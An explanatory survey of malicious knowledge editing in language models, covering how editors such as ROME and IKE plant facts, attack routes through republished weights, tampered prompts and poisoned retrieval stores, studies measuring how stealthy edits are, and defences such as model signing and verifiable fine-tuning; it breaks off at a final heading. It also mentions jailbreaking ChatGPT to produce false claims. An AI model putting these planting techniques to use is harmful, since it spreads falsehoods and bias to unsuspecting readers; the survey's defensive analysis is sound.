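# Defences against malicious knowledge editing in language models

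## What is knowledge editing, and where can a false edit enter?

Knowledge editing means changing individual facts in a large language model without retraining the whole model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one). In learning to do this, it also learns many facts about the world, which are stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. Some of these facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date when heads of government change or companies merge. Retraining a large model for each change would be far too expensive, so researchers have built editors designed to change one fact and leave the rest of the model's behaviour the same.

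The same tools can plant falsehoods, because an editor takes the new answer as an input and does not check whether it is true. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and warned that people could abuse direct editing to add misinformation or bias to a model. A malicious edit is a knowledge edit intended to make the model state something false, biased or harmful.

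### One fact, one edit

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the chancellor of Germany as an example. The subject is Germany, the relation is "has as chancellor", and the object, for a model whose training data ends before May 2025, is Olaf Scholz. To elicit the fact, one gives the model a prompt that names the subject and expresses the relation, such as "The chancellor of Germany is", and reads the continuation. The edit, written $(s, r, o \to o')$, corrects the fact by replacing Olaf Scholz with Friedrich Merz. The same procedure would insert disinformation if $o'$ were the name of a losing candidate.

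In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) say that an edited model should answer differently from the original only where the revised fact bears on the question. Their example is a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the edit, it should answer "Windhoek", even if the question is reworded, and its answers about other countries should not change. How far an edit should be expected to reach depends partly on the method. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

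### How the editors work

The least targeted editing method is ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training the model on the new fact until the model repeats it. Researchers who use fine-tuning as a baseline usually change the weights of only one layer. A stricter version also keeps every weight within a small fixed distance of its old value.

Locate-and-edit methods rely on a theory of where a model stores a fact. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, two components add to the token's hidden state, which is a vector of numbers. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. To find out which component recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 facts that it states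 correctly. They then scrambled the subject's name with noise, so that the model mostly lost the answer, and restored hidden states from the clean run to see which ones brought the answer back. States in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a strong effect, mostly through the MLPs.

Their explanation treats the MLP as a lookup table. Its first matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer one, the key $k$, which encodes the subject. Its second matrix, $W$, turns the key into a value $v = Wk$, which carries what the model has stored about that subject. Let $K$ be the matrix whose columns are the existing keys and $V$ the matrix of their values, so that $WK \approx V$. To edit a fact is then to add one more pair $(k_*, v_*)$ while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. ROME looks for the new matrix $\hat{W}$ that minimises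 $\|\hat{W}K - V\|$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. This is a least-squares problem with a linear constraint, and it has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

- $k_*$ is the key for the edited subject. ROME averages the keys that the model computes when the subject's name ends various short texts.
- $v_*$ is a value that makes the model produce $o'$. ROME finds it by numerical optimisation, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "{subject} is a", so that Germany remains a country.
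- $C = KK^T$ describes how keys are distributed in general. Meng and colleagues estimated it once per model, from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia text.
- $\Lambda$ is the gap between the value wanted and the value that the old matrix returns, scaled so that the constraint holds exactly. The superscript $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row.

The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ maps $k_*$ to $v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda$ times $k_*^T C^{-1} k$, a number that measures how closely $k$ resembles $k_*$. Subjects with very different keys keep their old values almost exactly, but those with similar keys can take on some of the new value. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and some methods for finding edits in the weights exploit this.

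The formula requires $C$ to have an inverse, which it lacks in some models. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that only about 37% of ROME edits succeeded in OPT-13B, compared with over 99% in the larger GPT-NeoX-20B on the same test set. They attributed the failure to a matrix with no inverse. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes how ROME writes to a layer fixed in advance, despite the family's name, rather than searching anew for each fact. ROME's successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

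Hypernetwork editors learn to predict the weight change instead of solving for it. KnowledgeEditor, by De Cao and colleagues, is a second network that takes the question, the old answer and the new answer, and outputs a change to the original model's parameters. It is trained so that the edited model also gives the new answer to paraphrases of the question, while its output probabilities on other inputs stay within a small margin of the original. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), trains small networks to turn the gradient, the direction in which fine-tuning would move the weights, into a more targeted update. MALMEN uses least squares to combine the updates for many facts without their cancelling one another out, and can edit thousands of facts at a time.

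Once trained, a hypernetwork edits very quickly. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEND made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, in 98 seconds, while ROME took more than 12 hours. But training takes hours to days and ties the hypernetwork to one set of weights. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), MEND gradually loses its ability to edit as successive edits move the model away from its original weights.

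External memories leave the model's original weights unchanged. SERAC, the editor in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), stores its edits in a cache. A classifier compares each incoming question with the cached edits. If one matches, a separate "counterfactual model" receives the edit along with the question and answers; otherwise the original model answers. GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), works at one layer inside the network. It keeps a codebook of keys, each with a value and a radius. When a hidden state falls within a key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's normal output with the stored value. Whoever runs the model can undo such edits by removing the module, so *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), which introduced the task of detecting edits, excluded them.

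In-context edits need very little tooling. The simplest kind puts the new fact before the question, and *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) cites one advantage over MEMIT, which is that the fact need not fit a set structure. IKE adds three kinds of examples, chosen for their similarity to the edit. According to *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), "copy" examples state the new fact, "update" examples rephrase it, and "retain" examples show similar facts that should not change. In a sample prompt from *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which develops the method further, a copy example reads "Andrey Malakhov spoke the language French", a false statement from the standard test data.

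### What a good score measures

Four measures recur in this literature. Write $f_\theta$ for the original model and $f_{\theta_e}$ for the edited one.

- *Efficacy*, which many papers call reliability, is the share of edited prompts $x$ for which the most probable answer is now the new object: $\arg\max_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x) = o'$.
- *Generalisation* is the same share over paraphrases of those prompts.
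- *Locality*, or specificity, is the share of unrelated prompts on which the answer has not moved: $f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x)$.
- *Portability* is accuracy on what follows from the edit. If a new president takes office, runs the example in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), the answer to "Which political party does the current President of the USA belong to?" may have to change too. *EAMET* (2025) also counts questions that use another name for the subject.

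Most of the prompts come from two datasets. zsRE is a question-answering set with over 240,000 training questions, each with a paraphrase. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records, each pairing a true triple with a false object drawn from the same relation. The objects are false because earlier tests often used answers that already had a high probability under the model, so an editing method could score well without changing much. A false fact starts with a low probability, so any success must come from the edit. Each record also has two paraphrases and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the true object. For example, an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris should leave the Louvre's location unchanged.

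CounterFact, the standard benchmark for knowledge editors, also measures how well an attack works. A high score means that the model has adopted falsehoods, repeats them when the prompt is paraphrased, and otherwise behaves normally. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond, a supporting detail that was not part of the edit. Every edit in CounterFact is false, so testing a defence only on CounterFact doesn't show how it handles true corrections.

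Meng and colleagues' results on GPT-J, over 2,000 CounterFact records, show how the weight editors differ (all figures in per cent):

| Editor | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with limit on weight change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

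Plain fine-tuning inserts the falsehood but also spreads it to nearly every neighbouring subject, so anyone who asked a few related questions would notice. ROME lowers the score on neighbouring subjects by about four points. The same damage hardly shows on zsRE, because its unrelated questions are drawn at random from all subjects, and Meng and colleagues call the benchmark's specificity score insensitive.

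These percentages somewhat overstate how well the editing methods work. For CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful when the new object becomes more probable than the true one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. *Has this Fact been Edited?* applied a stricter test, in which the new object had to be the model's top answer to a paraphrase. Of 1,000 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, 722 passed, compared with 127 of 1,000 MALMEN edits.

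Evidence on IKE's locality is mixed. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* reports that IKE's inventors found it disturbs other knowledge less than rival methods do. Yao and colleagues measured 35.57% locality for IKE on GPT-J with CounterFact, against 93.61% for ROME, and explain that text placed before every question also affects unrelated answers. The second result looks more useful to a defender because it comes from a single comparison under uniform conditions, though the models tested are small by current standards.

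Most editors do badly on portability. In the same comparison, ROME scored 46% on reversed questions and 51% on questions one reasoning step away, while MEND scored 0% and 11%. IKE reached 93% on reversed questions but only 55% on the one-step ones. So older knowledge that contradicts a planted fact often remains in the model alongside it, and an inspector can at least look for such contradictions.

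Weight edits also become less reliable as they accumulate. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) tested ten editors on long runs of successive edits and found that ROME, MEMIT and MEND kept almost none of their edits, while GRACE kept more than 90%. This is a serious defect for someone who maintains a model over years, but it doesn't affect an attacker who wants only one false answer.

### Republished weights

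Many developers publish their models' weights on platforms such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download a model, change it and upload the result. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how an attacker could use this. The attacker fine-tunes a public model to summarise news, uses a knowledge editor to add a few false or slanted facts, and publishes it as a better summariser, perhaps under a name close to the original's. The summaries may indeed be better. The platform doesn't verify that the publisher made only the changes it claims.

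People who download an edited model can inspect all its weights, and its hidden states on any question, but they can't see how the weights were changed. Youssef and colleagues formalise this by writing the edited matrix as $W'_V = W_V + W_N$, where $W_V$ is the original matrix and $W_N$ is the editor's update. The defender sees only the sum. If the base model is public, the defender can compare the two files, but a difference proves little by itself because genuine fine-tuning also changes the weights. Running speed doesn't reveal the edit either. According to *Position*, ROME alters at most 1% of the parameters and adds no computation when the model answers.

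An operator who builds a service on these weights can see everything that any other downloader can. The operator's customers see only text and sometimes the probabilities of the next token, which they can otherwise estimate by sampling answers to the same question many times. People who read an article or use software that someone else wrote with the model's help may not know that a model was involved. A weight edit adds nothing to the model's input to mark the fact as new, and the model computes the false answer in the same way as any other. A warning in the prompt therefore cannot point to a suspect sentence, and defence falls to whoever holds the weights, before or after deployment.

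Keeping the weights private narrows this route without closing it, since employees with access could make the same edit.

### Hidden text in the prompt

People often reach a remote model through an intermediary such as an app, a browser add-on or a reseller. The intermediary can add an in-context edit to the user's question before passing it on. Youssef and colleagues raise this in their position paper as a possible use of IKE, in which an attacker changes the model's answer by altering the prompt in transit. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights or a training run.

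The user sees only their question and the reply. The operator sees the full prompt but may be unable to tell which lines the user wrote, because many legitimate services also put instructions and reference material before a question. The model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens. Its weights are unchanged, so they still store the original answer, and the false statement is in plain text beside the question. This allows a kind of defence that is impossible when the false edit is in republished weights. The operator can compare the answers with and without the suspicious text, or try to make the model fall back on what it learned in training. The user can do neither and can only ask the same question by another route.

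### A store that others can write to

Many services use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a document store for passages that resemble the question and places them in the prompt. If outsiders can add to the store because it draws on a wiki, the open web or a shared company drive, they can plant a poisoned passage, written to be retrieved for a chosen question and to lead to a chosen false answer. The memories that SERAC and IKE use have the same weakness. SERAC consults the cached edit that best matches the question, so anyone who can write to the cache can influence every answer within the scope of an edit they add.

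The operator has the best view of these entries, which are stored outside the model, and can read them, record who wrote each one and when, and delete a bad one without changing the model's weights. GRACE is an exception because its codebook holds vectors, and nobody can tell by reading a vector that it represents a false claim about a chancellor. Even when the entries are readable, no one rereads a store of millions of passages. Users see the reply and, in services that cite their sources, the passages behind it.

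The model receives only the passages that the search step returned, usually without a reliable record of where each came from. But it may receive several passages on the same point from different authors, and if only one is planted, the others contradict it. This kind of check isn't available for an edited matrix or a tampered prompt. The operator can also filter passages by origin or weigh them against one another before the model answers.

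## How well do malicious edits work, and how visible are they?

CounterFact's falsehoods are arbitrary, such as a new location for the Eiffel Tower, and few people would gain from spreading them. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests claims that somebody might want to spread. Its dataset, EditAttack, contains 868 claims that contradict common knowledge, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". Another 100 "long-tail" claims use rare technical terms from five sciences, as in "Osteoblasts impede myelination", and 127 items express stereotypes about gender, race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. Chen and colleagues obtained the false claims by jailbreaking ChatGPT, or prompting it in ways that bypass its refusals. People and other models then checked that the claims were misleading.

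### Planting a chosen claim

Chen and colleagues compared ROME, single-layer fine-tuning, and in-context editing without examples. They used 100 of the commonsense claims and all the long-tail ones, and tested five open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the planted one. The portability test only gives the subject another name, as in "What do immunizations contain?"

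On Meta's Llama3-8b, ROME planted 90% of the commonsense claims and 52% of the long-tail ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that commonsense falsehoods are generally easier to inject. Their full results support this less firmly than the Llama3-8b figures suggest, because long-tail claims had higher efficacy in 6 of the 15 combinations of model and editor. Portability, by contrast, was higher for commonsense claims in all 15 combinations, and for ROME on Llama3-8b it was 72% against 29%. Some of this gap may come from the questions themselves. For example, one long-tail item replaces "tachyons" with "hypothetical particles", which is not really a synonym.

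Success also varied widely between models. In version 0.2 of Mistral-7b, fine-tuning planted only 35% of the commonsense claims, while the in-context edit planted 95%. This variation doesn't protect users of republished weights, since an attacker can try several editing methods and base models and upload whichever result works.

### One stereotype and many answers

The stereotype test describes a scene and asks a question that can't be answered from it, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. For example, a girl and a boy join a maths class, and the model is asked which of them performs poorly. After ROME planted the matching stereotypes, Llama3-8b gave the stereotyped answer on 92% of the gender items, up from 44%, and on all the race items, up from 15%. There were only 25 gender items and 27 race items, so each item changes its group's score by about four percentage points.

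Chen and colleagues then planted one stereotype at a time and asked questions about all five kinds of bias. A single ROME edit about gender raised Llama3-8b's average bias score on gender, and also on race, religion and sexual orientation. Fine-tuning had similar effects, while the in-context edit had far weaker ones. They call the damage to fairness "catastrophic", which seems too strong because the score counts every definite answer as biased, whichever person it names. An edit that replaces "unknown" with "female" may only make the model more likely to guess, and the experiment included no neutral edit for comparison. The effect also depended heavily on which sentence was planted. Across fine-tuning runs on five different gender stereotypes, the scores on race questions had a standard deviation of 21.8 points.

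Whatever the cause, this side effect makes the attack harder to hide, because a routine fairness test could detect that the model has started giving definite answers to undecidable questions.

### Why general test scores stay flat

To measure stealth, Chen and colleagues tested whether a single edit lowers Llama3-8b's scores on general benchmarks. The unedited model scored 62.40% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and 35.81% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. After one ROME edit that planted misinformation, the averages were 61.12% and 35.24%. (The test also included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the reported 99.6% is implausible for a model of this size.) Chen and colleagues infer that edited models are hard to tell from unedited ones. Because benign corrections changed the scores about as little, they also infer that harmful edits are hard to tell from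 helpful ones.

The scores are weak evidence for this. A benchmark score over $N$ questions is an average,

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. If an edit changes $m$ of the answers, the score can move by at most $m/N$. A false claim about vaccines that affects one question in a thousand moves the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, and if no question concerns vaccines it may not move the score at all. The BoolQ score had a standard deviation of 0.89 points across the five ROME edits, so it could not register one changed fact. Flat scores do mean that someone who compares general benchmarks before downloading a model won't notice the edit. They don't tell us whether a test aimed at the fact, its neighbours or the weights would find it.

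Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, report similar stealth scores. Their figures for bias edits are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, so they add no independent support, but the new figures for misinformation show nearly as little change. ROME lowered Llama3-8B's BoolQ score from 62.2% to 61.1%. In a separate test of locality, however, it left only 41.7% of the same model's answers intact. Edits can therefore do a great deal of local damage while barely changing general scores. Mao and colleagues also report that a trained classifier recognised many edits.

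### From a planted fact to a conclusion

The benchmark mainly tests how a planted fact affects reasoning. If an edit gives a person a false citizenship, the answer to a question about the head of state of that person's country should change too. Mao and colleagues combined existing datasets into 6,863 items on misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour, of which 4,868 require two or more reasoning steps. On the multi-step items, they measured how often the model recalls the planted fact, gets the separate steps right, and reaches the final answer that the planted facts imply. The model succeeds on the final question if it gives that answer to at least one paraphrase of it.

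The percentages below are the results for Llama3-8B on invented facts. WISE is a memory-based editor that Mao and colleagues group with the in-context methods.

| Editor | Planted fact recalled | Separate steps | Final answer before edit | Final answer after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 59.4 | 15.6 | 21.0 |
| MEMIT | 92.0 | 56.7 | 15.0 | 16.1 |
| IKE | 55.9 | 38.8 | 13.8 | 30.1 |
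| WISE | 100.0 | 59.6 | 13.3 | 47.9 |

ROME made the model repeat every planted fact but barely changed its conclusions. The same model's scores before editing vary by more than two points, so MEMIT's one-point gain means very little. WISE did much better here, but on Mistral-7B it raised the final score only from 22.3% to 25.7%.

In-context edits can spread further into a model's answers. On GPT-4, IKE achieved 93.2% recall but only 29.2% on final answers, whereas PokeMQA, an editor that breaks a question into steps and looks for relevant edits at each one, reached 69.5%. Stronger reasoning may help a falsehood spread, as Mao and colleagues suggest, but PokeMQA also reached 63.2% on the older GPT-3.5-turbo, so the choice of editor mattered far more than the choice of model.

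They also argue that plausible falsehoods spread more easily. Their evidence is that ROME edits reflecting real changes in the world led to the implied final answer in 45.6% of cases on Llama3-8B, compared with 21.0% for invented facts. But the number of steps in the questions could explain much of the gap, since about three quarters of the questions on real changes have only two steps, compared with 38% of those on invented facts.

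### From an answer to a decision

A model that doesn't reach the planted conclusion may still give the true one, or a wrong answer that nobody planted. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, separated these outcomes. They continued training whole models, rather than using a knowledge editor, on text that included false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models received the same training with the true capitals. In the main experiment, the false sentences appeared 1,000 times for each altered fact. That is a very large amount, about 35% of the training tokens in the runs where Tian and Rizoiu counted them, so applying the results to a single ROME edit takes some extrapolation.

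Their test uses the model's answers to choose a city. A board lists eight cities, including the true capital of a country and the planted one. Each city has a code of seven binary digits, and each of seven questions asks whether the capital is among the four cities with a 1 in a given position. The model answers from memory without seeing the board. A fixed program then picks the city whose code differs from the answers in the fewest places, so the choice can change only if the answers change. Any two codes differ in four places, so one wrong answer isn't enough to change the choice. For the planted capital to win, the model's answers must match its code on at least three of the four questions that separate it from the true capital, or on two if the tie-break favours it.

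For the direct test, Tian and Rizoiu compared the probabilities of the two capitals as endings to simple sentences. Four of their eight models show the range of results (in per cent, with the control before the arrow and the falsely trained model after it):

| Model | Planted capital preferred in direct test | Planted capital chosen in game | True capital chosen in game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
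| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |

Across all eight models, false training raised the direct preference for the planted capital to between 95.8% and 100%, but increased planted choices in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls. The error-correcting codes probably explain part of this gap. They can't explain all of it, because even on a single question that separates the two capitals, the falsely trained Qwen2.5-0.5B favoured the planted side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls.

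Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points of accuracy but chose the planted answer only 10.3 points more often. Tian and Rizoiu explain that when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the planted one, the program can arrive at a third city. Someone investigating such a mistake would have no obvious reason to suspect the fact that caused it.

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether training a model on the truth repairs it. They did this three times with Qwen2.5-1.5B, after training in which false sentences had replaced all the true ones about the target countries. The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, but they scored 10.8% in the game, slightly below chance. Control models given the same correction scored 88.4%.

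Tian and Rizoiu describe this as a correction that restores the fact but not the decisions built on it. Before the correction, the same models had scored between 81% and 94% in the game, so the correction itself did the damage. A surviving falsehood doesn't seem to be the cause, because the corrected models chose the planted capital on only 25 of 825 boards and their yes/no answers were close to random. The finding is narrow. When the original false training had kept the true sentences alongside the false ones, corrected models scored 82.7%. In tests on Llama and Gemma, correction impaired the controls as well, so the false training can't explain the impairment there. I take these results as a reason to test repaired models on tasks as well as on the repaired fact, not as evidence that corrections usually fail.

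### What questioning a model can miss

An auditor who questions a model has to choose which facts to ask about, and general benchmarks don't help with that choice. Tian and Rizoiu tested Qwen3.5-9B on 14,042 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The model scored only 0.31 points lower after training on false information about a capital than after matching training on true information.

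A malicious edit can affect a model's choices even if the model still answers correctly when an auditor tests the edited fact. With 500 false sentences per fact, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 boards on which a correct choice became the planted one. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about three boards. In those 15 cases, the average preference for the true capital had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 nats per token (a unit of log-probability), so the model barely favoured the correct answer. An auditor who can read token probabilities and has a trusted copy of the model should compare these margins, not just mark answers right or wrong.

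The visibility of a malicious edit also depends on how the question is asked. Tian and Rizoiu asked three Qwen2.5-1.5B models trained on false capitals for facts such as the currency used in a country's capital. When the models gave only the answer, it matched the planted city on 1 of 231 questions. When they had to name the capital first, it matched on 63. This result is tentative because only four prompts passed the strictest checks, such as whether the model knew the planted city's currency. It suggests asking each question both with and without the intermediate step.

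Open-ended prompts can reveal claims that a narrow check misses. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose and took legal action of some kind against 183, but Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on 100 misleading passages, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings. The model said people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that didn't mention arson.

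Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so an auditor who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of them. A follow-up experiment varied the number and the wording separately, and passages that said "arrests for arson" taught the false claim even when they gave the correct figure of 24. Someone has to read the answers for meaning to find such claims, and in this study two people labelled all 240 by hand.

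## What can be checked before an edit or an edited model is accepted?

Questioning a model reveals a false fact only if someone asks about it. An operator can check where the weights or a proposed edit came from without knowing what to ask, and can do so before the model answers anyone. These checks work differently for people who download a finished model than for operators who receive requests to edit their own model.

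### Signed files

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated in *PoisonGPT* how a downloaded model can carry a malicious edit. They worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from. They used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that developed GPT-J. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%, as one would expect, since ToxiGen does not test knowledge of the moon landing.

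The demonstration doesn't show how many people would be deceived by such a model. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin made the edit public.

A cryptographic hash would have exposed the switch. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If EleutherAI publishes the hash of its weights, a user can hash the downloaded file and compare the two. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace the published hash too, so the user also needs to know who vouches for that hash.

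A digital signature provides that link. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It works as follows:

1. The publisher computes a hash for every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
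2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key.
3. The user checks the signature with the matching public key, which shows that the key's holder signed this manifest.
4. The user recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.
5. The user checks that the signer is the publisher they expected.

Many publishers don't want to look after private keys for years. Sigstore, the signing service that OpenSSF recommends, lets them log in with an existing account instead. It issues a short-lived certificate tied to that account and records the signature in a public log.

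Only the last step matters for a model like PoisonGPT, because the owner of the EleuterAI account could have signed the edited model with a valid signature. Google (2023) argued that signing makes such attacks detectable, because a tampered model either fails the check or can be traced to the attacker. But tracing an attacker to a throwaway account doesn't help much, and the check will succeed for a user who copies the expected name from the fake page.

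A valid signature shows who published a model's files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model's facts are true. If an employee plants a false edit before the company signs the model, the signature will still be valid. Google (2025) acknowledged this limit when it announced the first stable version of the signing software, whose guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

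Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its own catalogue. Kaggle, Google's model hub, worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload (OpenSSF, *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore*, 2025). On Hugging Face, individual publishers can add signatures, and Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it does so for its Command models. In OpenSSF's July 2026 interview *Signing the Future*, the head of the signing project said that hubs and model-loading software still needed to adopt the standard more widely. Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for malicious code, but these scans would not detect an edit that only makes a model give false answers.

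### Comparing a model with its original

A user who has the original weights can compare hashes to detect a change, and subtract the original weights from the new ones to locate it. If the attacker made only a single ROME edit, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix, where it has rank one. That pattern would be a strong reason to suspect that an editing method was used.

But attackers have good reason to fine-tune the model too, as in the example of the news summariser with a few false facts added. For the matrix that ROME edits, the user then sees

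$$W' - W = \Delta_{\text{ft}} + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ft}}$ is the change from fine-tuning and the last term is the malicious edit. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of the matrix, which hides the rank-one pattern. A low-rank difference isn't proof of an edit either, because LoRA, a popular and cheap fine-tuning method, makes low-rank changes by design.

Many users can't make this comparison because the original is private or they don't know which model it was. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, of which 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some of the others may be original models with no base to name, so the share of derived models that name their base may be higher than 29.6%. Without the original, a user can only look for traces of an edit in the weights of the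 model they have.

A developer's signature on the original model also doesn't cover quantised copies, because their hashes differ from the original's. These copies store each weight in fewer bits to save memory, and people who run models on their own computers often use them. Someone other than the original developer usually makes the copy. That person can sign it, but their signature doesn't show that they started from the developer's weights.

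Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same file. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded all the inputs required by Liu and Tsai's protocol. Every repository was bound to miss one of them, the software environment, because GGUF has no standard field for it.

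The zero reflects poor records more than an inability to reproduce the files. For four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai reproduced the weights of seven out of eight files exactly after adding two missing settings. These were the precision used for each part of the model and whether the compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which changes the rounding. In a separate test on one model, turning this fusion off gave identical files on both kinds of computer and barely affected prediction quality.

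The match has to be exact. Liu and Tsai also tested statistical comparisons that tolerate small rounding differences. These caught random tampering above a certain level but missed a targeted change to the model's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens), and a malicious knowledge edit is also a targeted change. Even an exact match rules out tampering only during quantisation. If the full-precision weights already contained a false edit, quantising them honestly would also produce a match.

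### Proving how a model was made

A lineage record states which model and data someone started from and what they did with them. OpenSSF plans to include such statements in version 2 of its signing format, for example that model B is a quantisation of model A. The current format allows one statement per file, so a model with a long history could need dozens of files. OpenSSF first proposed putting all the statements on separate lines of one file, but someone could then delete an inconvenient line. In either format, the signature identifies who made the claim but doesn't show whether it is true.

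Youssef and colleagues argue in a position paper that hubs let people republish models without this verification. They rate readers who encounter AI-written text second-hand as the most vulnerable group, because these readers have no information about its origin. They rate the vulnerability of model developers and fine-tuners as low unless their own employees carry out the attack. These ratings are their judgements, and they did not measure how often such attacks happen.

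One of its proposed remedies is a voluntary "Edit Declaration Badge" for publishers who disclose which facts they edited and how. Hubs would display these publishers' models more prominently. The badge would help honest publishers explain their work, but an attacker could declare ten harmless corrections and leave out a false edit. As long as the badge is optional, users can't infer much from its absence either.

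Youssef and colleagues also suggest training models so that any edit damages their general abilities unless the editor has a private key. They concede this may be difficult and don't offer a method. If it worked, people who download a model could not correct its facts without the key, and an employee with the key could still plant a falsehood.

Huynh and Hardouin's most promising proposal is to verify that a published model results from the training its publisher describes. Repeating the training to check this is rarely practical. They point out that it costs too much for large models, and that randomness in hardware and software makes it almost impossible to get the same weights again.

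Cryptographic proofs could avoid the repetition. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) present a system that proves a model was produced from a public starting point by a declared training program and a dataset fixed in advance. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. They say the system is already feasible for fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses a similar problem for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The customer knows the hash of the starting weights, the dataset and the training settings, and checks that the provider's result follows from them.

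Either approach should reveal that someone applied ROME to a news summariser after training, because the declared training would not produce the published weights. Someone would still have to read the training data to find any false sentences in it, because the proof would confirm only that the publisher trained on that data.

### A record for every edit

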